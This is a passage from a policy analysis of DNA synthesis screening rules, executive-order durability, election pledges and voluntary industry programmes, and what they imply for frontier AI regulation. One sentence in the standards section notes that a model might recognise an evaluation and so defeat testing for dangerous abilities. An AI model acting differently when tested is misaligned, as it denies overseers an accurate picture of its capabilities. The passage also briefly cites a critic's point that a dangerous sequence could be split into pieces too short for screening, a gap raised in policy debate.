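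Suppliers that screen their orders have a commercial reason to want a law requiring it. Screening needs experts to examine doubtful orders, and their time has not become cheaper as the price of DNA has fallen. Suppose, for illustration, that checking an order costs $50. That adds 5% to the price of a $1,000 order but 25% to the price of a $200 order. At the lower price, a supplier that skips the check can undercut its rivals by a wide margin. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

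The government was also slow to revise the guidance, although it had cited flexibility as a reason for making it voluntary. In 2010 it promised regular reviews, but one that the White House began in 2018 lapsed after a few meetings. Officials restarted the work in August 2020 and published the revised guidance in October 2023, 13 years after the original. The new version covered RNA and single-stranded DNA, and sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), whereas the original covered stretches of 200.

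The first real obligation came through research funding. Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, led the White House science office (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. Nobody would have checked those declarations at first. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security were supposed to develop ways to test suppliers, but had not finished when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

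Mehta and Hopkins say that revoking the order left the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the funding condition was due to begin, Trump signed a separate order on biological research that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and required the new version to include stronger enforcement. Supporters of screening described it in the new president's terms. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for the advocacy group ARI, praised the order for putting "America First".

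The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects it to be in full force in October 2027 (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The change of president therefore delayed a binding funding condition by about two and a half years, but the new policy is stricter than the one it replaced.

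| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must use approved suppliers | Federally funded researchers | Federally funded life scientists and their institutions |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own declaration | NIST tests the screening service, and health officials publish a list of approved suppliers |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
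| Machines that print DNA in the laboratory | Checks on who buys them | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because compliance affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, a false assurance could lead to a lawsuit. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, guidance from a research-training organisation, describes the main change as a move away from suppliers vouching for themselves. The Pentagon had already made the same change with its contractors.

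### What research money can and cannot reach

The American government has unusual influence over this market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. Suppose a supplier sells $100 million of DNA a year at a 10% profit margin, with three-quarters of sales going to funded customers. If it lost those customers by refusing to screen, it would lose $7.5 million a year in profit, so it would be better off spending $3 million on screening. A supplier with the same sales and margin but only 5% of sales to funded customers would lose just $500,000 by refusing, so it would save money by not screening. A privately funded customer with bad intentions would look for the second supplier.

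Estimates of who the customers are may also overstate the government's share of sales. Mehta and Hopkins list drug companies, which can pay for much of their own research, among the largest buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American work on human pathogens has no federal funding. The May 2025 order aimed to bring that research under screening rules too, but the November 2026 policy only encourages suppliers to screen all orders.

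The policy's details leave other gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, objected that somebody could split a dangerous sequence into pieces too short for screening and order them from different suppliers, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a summary of coverage in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for DNA-printing machines apply only to new ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would get the money for it. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, and any later president can revise the policy.

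Only Congress can extend the duty to every supplier, and it has been considering bills since 2023. In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which directs the commerce secretary to write the regulations. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the House has its own bipartisan bill. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Both bills will need to be reintroduced by then.

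Industry opposition cannot explain the delay. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a June 2026 open letter asking Congress for compulsory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, but their support is weaker evidence because other companies would bear the cost. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) called screening one of the "increasingly rare issues with genuine bipartisan momentum". Mehta and Hopkins blame general congressional dysfunction, including disputes over which committee is in charge. No attack has yet forced Congress to act, and few voters have heard of gene synthesis. Congress may have been able to act on telemarketing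 calls in days because they annoyed millions of people every evening.

Two American states provide a small test of Liu's argument. In 2021 a Maryland bill proposed to certify suppliers and fine uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. A technology trade group objected that regulation was a federal matter, and the sponsor withdrew the bill. The following year California passed a narrower law that told the California State University system to buy from suppliers with safeguards and asked the University of California to do the same. The purchasing rule passed and the industry-wide rule failed, as Liu would predict. But from 2006 the federal government could also have used its control over money to impose a binding rule without Congress, and no administration did so until 2024.

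The British government's October 2024 guidance on screening gene synthesis orders is voluntary, like its original code for connected devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require screening across the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. If it passes, the EU will again have legislated for an industry that the US government regulates mainly through conditions on funding.

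### How far AI resembles these fields

| | Companies a general law would cover | Government's share of demand | Ease of checking compliance | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Most businesses | Small | Moderate: policies are public, but use of data is not | Fast |
| Cybersecurity | Infrastructure operators and many others | Total for agencies, small elsewhere | Moderate: auditors can score an organisation | Fast, but the five functions have lasted |
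| Connected devices | Thousands of makers, importers and shops | Small | High for passwords and published information | Slow for basic flaws |
| Gene synthesis | A specialised group of suppliers | Large | Fairly high: inspectors can place test orders | Moderate, now faster because of AI |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps a dozen or two developers | Small, but valuable to developers | Low for dangerous abilities, high for published documents | Very fast |

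Frontier AI is closest to gene synthesis in its number of companies and furthest from privacy, where the rules have to suit corner shops as well as large companies. A small group of companies can organise voluntary screening or testing more easily, as the DNA suppliers did, because each can see what the others are doing. But having few companies did not lead to a law for gene synthesis, and the device industry got one despite having thousands of firms.

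Liu thinks the government has enough purchasing power to use the cybersecurity route for AI. Developers do value government business. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. But the direct sums are modest. In July 2025 four developers won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon paid that in a single year, it would be 4% of revenue for a developer at the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold. A DNA supplier might have to close if it lost its federally funded customers, but a large AI developer could turn down a contract whose safety conditions cost more than it earned.

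The federal government already uses procurement to influence how AI models behave, though not mainly for safety. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of "ideological neutrality". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift limits on military uses of its models. The government could add independent testing to its contracts just as quickly, but a later president could remove it. The requirement would last longer if Congress first put the testing duty in a statute, as it did with security standards before Trump's 2017 order.

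Standards are a harder problem for AI. An inspector can check a device's default password in minutes, and NIST can send a gene synthesis supplier disguised test orders to see how many it catches. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model could help to build a weapon, especially if the model can recognise an evaluation. Gene synthesis is beginning to have a similar problem. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to design sequences that screening against a list of known threats would miss. Some AI duties would still be as easy to check as the British device rules. These include publishing a safety framework, reporting an incident by a deadline and giving a testing institute access on request.

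States have begun to write NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into law, as they did with its cybersecurity framework. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), Texas's AI law treats the AI framework as a safe harbour, which protects companies that follow it. Colorado's first AI Act did something similar, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that the state repealed and replaced it in 2026. The defence in Ohio's cybersecurity law is more durable because it applies to ordinary negligence claims, which exist whether or not the legislature regulates security. Colorado's defence applied to duties in the AI Act itself, so it could last only as long as those duties did. The NIST AI framework survived the revocation of Biden's order "because it is a standard, not a rule", in the view of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

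AI also changes faster than the other technologies. A ban on default passwords made as much sense in 2024 as in 2018, so the years Britain spent on its Act did little harm to its content. An AI law that took as long, five and a half years, and was finished in December 2026 would have been started before ChatGPT existed, so its details could not have been fixed at the start. The British device Act leaves its detailed requirements to regulations, and the pending Senate bill on DNA would do the same. Officials would still have to keep those rules up to date, and American officials took 13 years to revise their voluntary guidance on gene synthesis, even though the revision needed no legislation.

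## What studies of many pledges, orders and voluntary programmes show

Researchers have assembled large samples of election pledges, executive orders and voluntary schemes. Few of these concern AI, but they give a baseline for judging whether the AI cases are unusual. The AI commitments alone cannot show how often governments break their promises in general, because there are only a few of them and people notice the broken ones most.

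### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examines whether parties kept more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government kept a clear majority of their pledges at least partly. Rates were highest in countries where one party often governs alone, including Britain and Canada, and lower where coalitions are normal, such as Italy and Ireland. US presidents' parties kept over 60% on average, about the same as some parties in coalitions.

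The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if they could later check whether the party had done what it said. This excluded a line about supporting fair treatment for all, but would probably include Labour's 2024 promise of binding regulation for the developers of the most powerful AI models. The researchers used laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and other records to judge whether each pledge was fully, partially or not fulfilled. When seven of them separately judged the same 40 pledges, pairs agreed 93% of the time on average.

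The main rates count partially fulfilled pledges together with fully fulfilled ones, which makes governments' records look better. For example, if Parliament passes the cyber security clause that lets ministers inspect AI companies, a researcher might well mark Labour's promise as partially fulfilled.

An earlier manuscript by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) gives more detailed figures, based on 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns. The last row of the table is calculated from the others by subtraction.

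| Pledges by parties that went on to govern | Number | Kept at least partially |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,547 | 59% |
| British governments, 1974–1997 | 575 | 86% |
| Swedish single-party minority governments | 129 | 87% |
| Swedish majority coalition | 135 | 68% |
| Promises to keep things as they were | 755 | 89% |
| Promises to change something | 7,792 | 56% |

A government can keep most promises to maintain the status quo by doing nothing, and the veto players who block new laws also protect existing ones. A promise of a new statute can fail at any stage from drafting to commencement. Sunak's government needed no bill to keep its promise not to legislate on AI at first, but Labour's promise required one.

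The manuscript also compares types of government, controlling for economic growth, time in office and other differences. The odds that a party in a majority coalition kept a pledge were 0.34 times those of a party governing alone with a majority. If the single party had an 80% chance of keeping a pledge (odds of 4 to 1), the coalition party would have a chance of about 58% (odds of 1.36 to 1). Single-party minority governments did no worse than single-party majority governments. A Canadian Liberal minority government that took office in 2004 and lasted little more than a year still kept 72% of its pledges at least partially. The lack of a majority therefore explains only part of why Canada's AI bill died.

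Labour's missing AI bill is not remarkable by British standards, since a government that keeps 86% of its pledges still breaks about one in seven. But that figure comes from governments that left office by 1997, and it counts minor and major promises equally. It is also too early to judge Labour, because it does not have to call an election until 2029, and in the manuscript's main model each extra year in office raised the odds of keeping a pledge by 44%.

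Most AI commitments fall outside these studies. Kyle's testing code, the White House's promise to pursue bipartisan legislation and Australia's guardrails came from people already in office, not from election manifestos. Such promises may be kept less often than manifesto pledges, because no party has campaigned on them and few voters would notice if they lapsed.

### How long orders and statutes last

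Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied US executive orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the chance in each period that an order still in force will end. Thrower's theory is that an order's lifespan depends partly on conditions when the president signed it and partly on later politics. Thrower found that orders made during conflict between the president and Congress last longer (a finding summarised later in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*), and credits their higher quality and the broader agreement behind them. Biden's AI order does not fit this pattern, because it lasted less than 15 months even though Republicans controlled the House when he signed it.

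The pattern is uncertain. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's data and found errors, including 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. After correcting them, they could make the effect of each main variable positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other factors they included. The most robust result was for disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one now in office. They also point out that one order Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in the original data. It cancelled more than 360 orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive", so a raw count of revocations overstates how often presidents reverse each other's policies.

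Lowande and Poznansky's analysis covers about 6,500 presidential orders up to January 2021. Presidents revoked about a quarter of them. The chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was about 11%, and a change of party in the White House added about 4.5 percentage points. Presidents were less likely to revoke an order if the government had already sold, moved or reassigned property or staff under it, since cancelling the order would not undo the result. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and some other military equipment from police forces. Trump cancelled the order two years later, but the police did not get the equipment back, because the military had already scrapped most of it.

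Biden's AI order, which mostly told agencies to write rules, reports and guidance, was easy to reverse. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* reports that presidents reversed orders at nearly the same rate whether they succeeded a president of the other party (7.8%) or their own (7.1%). It suggests that this is because most orders are routine, while the few that set important policies keep changing. An order on a prominent subject such as AI is therefore at greater risk of reversal than the average order.

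The averages may also be out of date. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter earlier orders, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in 2001, and Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009. On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. *Swept Away* (Rudalevige 2026) treats rescinding a predecessor's directives as normal, but presents Trump's early use of executive action as a sharp increase. If new presidents now cancel their predecessors' orders in bulk, older revocation rates understate the risk that an order signed today will be revoked. Because Trump rescinded so many directives together, the end of Biden's AI order is also weaker evidence about AI policy in particular.

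Later Congresses can also change statutes. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines which significant American laws were later amended. It argues that a law is less secure if the parties or the two chambers disagreed when it was made. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress was more likely to cut, restructure or end a programme as the party make-up of Congress moved away from what it was when the programme was created. An election can therefore weaken a statutory programme, though more slowly than it can end an order.

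*Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later revoked 31% of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013, amended 21% and superseded 9%. Half of all the orders changed in at least one of these ways. The 31% should be compared with the share of statutes that Congress repeals outright, which is much rarer than amendment. Comparing it with the share that Congress amends would be misleading, because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Even when revocation is compared with repeal, the samples differ, because the figures for orders include routine ones on matters such as pay and public land, while Maltzman and Shipan looked only at significant laws.

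Counts of repeals and amendments also miss laws that a president declines to enforce. Rudalevige describes how Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok ban, which Congress had passed by wide margins and the Supreme Court had upheld. The Act remained law, so a study of amendments would record it as intact. A president could also decline to enforce a federal AI statute if its only enforcer were under the president's control. Drafters could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general or private parties bring cases.

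An executive order's effects can also outlast the order itself. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that a sympathetic president can help a weak group by starting a feedback loop that softens opposition to its demands. Biden's order may have started a similar process. It led to the AI Safety Institute, which large companies then asked Congress to authorise in law and which Trump kept.

### Voluntary programmes and the companies that join them

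The best evidence on voluntary programmes comes from environmental policy. In *Reality Check* (2007), the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected seven case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. In each study, researchers tried to estimate what companies would have done without the programme. Most gains were modest, often around 5%, and Morgenstern and Pizer found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvement.

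Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, is a closer parallel to the AI pledges because companies promised to manage dangerous technology better after a disaster had damaged public trust. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association adopted the programme in 1989 and required its members to take part, but at first the programme had no outside audits or real penalties for members that fell short.

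Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared plants owned by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical plants, using the toxic releases that companies had to report to the government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions. Their measure covered only reported pollution, so it could have missed gains in areas such as preventing accidents.

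All such evaluations face a selection problem, because companies choose whether to join. The table shows how this can mislead, with invented figures for the share of recommended safety tests that AI developers run.

| Developers | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| Others | 20% | 32% | +12 points |

Signatories ran more tests than non-signatories before they signed, and then improved less. If researchers had only the "after" column, the pledge would appear to have raised testing by 46 percentage points. Comparing the changes could also mislead, because developers that already run most of the tests have less room to improve. The bias can be reversed if companies with poor records join to repair their reputations.

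Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in a later study of Responsible Care by using factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have affected its pollution directly. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. One possible reason is that membership improved a company's reputation without requiring it to do more. The result depends on the assumption that the chosen factors had no direct effect on pollution, which nobody can fully test.

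Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese (2009), reviewing research on voluntary environmental programmes, stressed that a programme's total effect depends on how many companies join and how much each one improves. Stricter requirements may change members' behaviour more but attract fewer companies. They also noted that non-members may copy what members do, in which case comparing the two groups understates the programme's benefit.

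The 2023 White House pledges are harder to evaluate than most of these programmes because there is no consistent record of what the companies did before they signed. An average improvement may also be less useful against catastrophic AI risks than against pollution. The air gets cleaner if nine of ten factories cut their emissions, but careful testing by nine of ten AI developers gives little protection if the tenth releases a model that helps people build biological weapons. Modest average gains are therefore a weaker argument for a voluntary approach to AI than to energy use.

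### How many AI rules can anyone enforce?

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant (2021) made an early attempt to count AI's soft law. They collected 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, including principles, standards, codes and strategies, and found that about 90% dated from 2017 or later. Only about 31% publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing their commitments. The count is now mainly of historical interest because it ends before ChatGPT and the frontier pledges. It also relied on published information, so it could not show whether organisations used the mechanisms they described or had others they kept private.

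In 2026 Schwab and colleagues found a similar gap between writing rules and enforcing them. Of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, 16 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct and reporting incidents. But most of those provisions were not in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Governments also tended not to give their evaluation bodies power to act on the results. The study counts provisions, although one strong duty can matter more than ten weak ones, and its sample leaves out the United States and China.

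Governments do not always carry out binding instructions to their own agencies either. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2023) checked public records for 45 AI requirements from two executive orders and an Act of Congress. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of them, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), though agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it. Agencies seem to have done better with Biden's AI order, but the White House itself reported that they had met its early deadlines.

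Officials also rarely attach AI conditions to federal funding. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dan Bateyko and Karen Levy, who found explicit AI safeguards in only nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities. The government could have added such conditions without a new law, as it did for gene synthesis, so a lack of votes in Congress explains only part of the gap in American AI rules.

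### What members of North Carolina's AI council said

Most of these studies use governments' published documents to infer why they chose soft instruments. Gaikwad and colleagues also interviewed nine people involved in the choice, all members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body. They held the interviews before and after the council released its July 2026 plan for the state's use of AI. They also read 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and recorded whether each provision was binding and who could invoke it.

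The state first adopted measures that let officials see what its agencies were doing. A policy of August 2025 required agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems, and an executive order the next month created oversight teams. The August policy also requires agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but denies those people any enforceable right. The July 2026 plan's 25 recommendations, which include a way for the public to give feedback, are advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues found no provision in force that gives people a specific right to challenge an AI-assisted decision by the state, although people refused benefits can use the ordinary appeals process.

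Council members gave several reasons for this order of events. The governor could create inventories and oversight teams alone, but new rights needed the legislature, where two bills with enforcement provisions had stalled in committee without anyone voting them down. A statute would also have to survive legal challenges and define terms such as "high-risk", which one member recalled as difficult. An existing office can compile an inventory as part of its routine work, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. One member said some commitments moved slowly because they would demand too much of the people carrying them out. The same member said that the strategic roadmap contains recommendations, while mandates come through the budget.

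Members also described views that favoured quick, visible action. They saw AI as unavoidable, thought the first states to organise would gain an advantage, and doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead. Several thought public trust had to come first. An executive order suited these views because the governor could issue it quickly and the public could see it. A right to challenge a decision would mostly help people later, after something had gone wrong.

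North Carolina did pass one AI law with strong remedies, a 2024 Act that made it a felony to create or share AI-generated sexual images of identifiable minors and let people depicted in realistic fake images sue for damages. As with Britain's deepfake ban, legislators could identify both a victim and a wrongdoer. Gaikwad and colleagues draw on the political scientist Deborah Stone, who argued that a problem is easiest to turn into policy when someone has caused it intentionally. Nobody intends an error in a benefits system, and the agency responsible is part of the government that would have to write the rule.

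The nine interviewees came from one state and cannot represent governments in general, and council members have reason to describe their own choices as sensible. The study concerned agencies' use of AI, not the testing of frontier models, and included no interviews with residents. Members disagreed about the industry's role. One described companies as "begging for guardrails", while another warned that the large model developers had enormous influence and interests of their own.

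US federal policy gives some support to the idea that requirements to list AI systems last longer than rights for individuals. Agencies have had to list their uses of AI since December 2020, through two changes of president. In 2024 the Biden administration also required them to notify people and let them opt out, but the Trump administration removed both duties in April 2025. It kept the lists, along with two protections for individuals, human oversight and a way to appeal. Listing systems costs agencies less and exposes them to fewer complaints than letting people opt out.

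Gaikwad and colleagues warn that visible measures could build public trust before any binding protection exists, and that legislators might then treat AI as already governed. They do not claim that this has happened in North Carolina, but the state's timetable provides a way to check. Its feedback mechanism is due in December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions in March 2027, and a progress report in June 2027. If officials are working towards binding protections, those steps should make clear who can act on a complaint, and bills that match the recommendations should advance in the 2027 session. If officials instead cite the inventories and the plan as reasons to wait, the visible measures will have made a law less likely.
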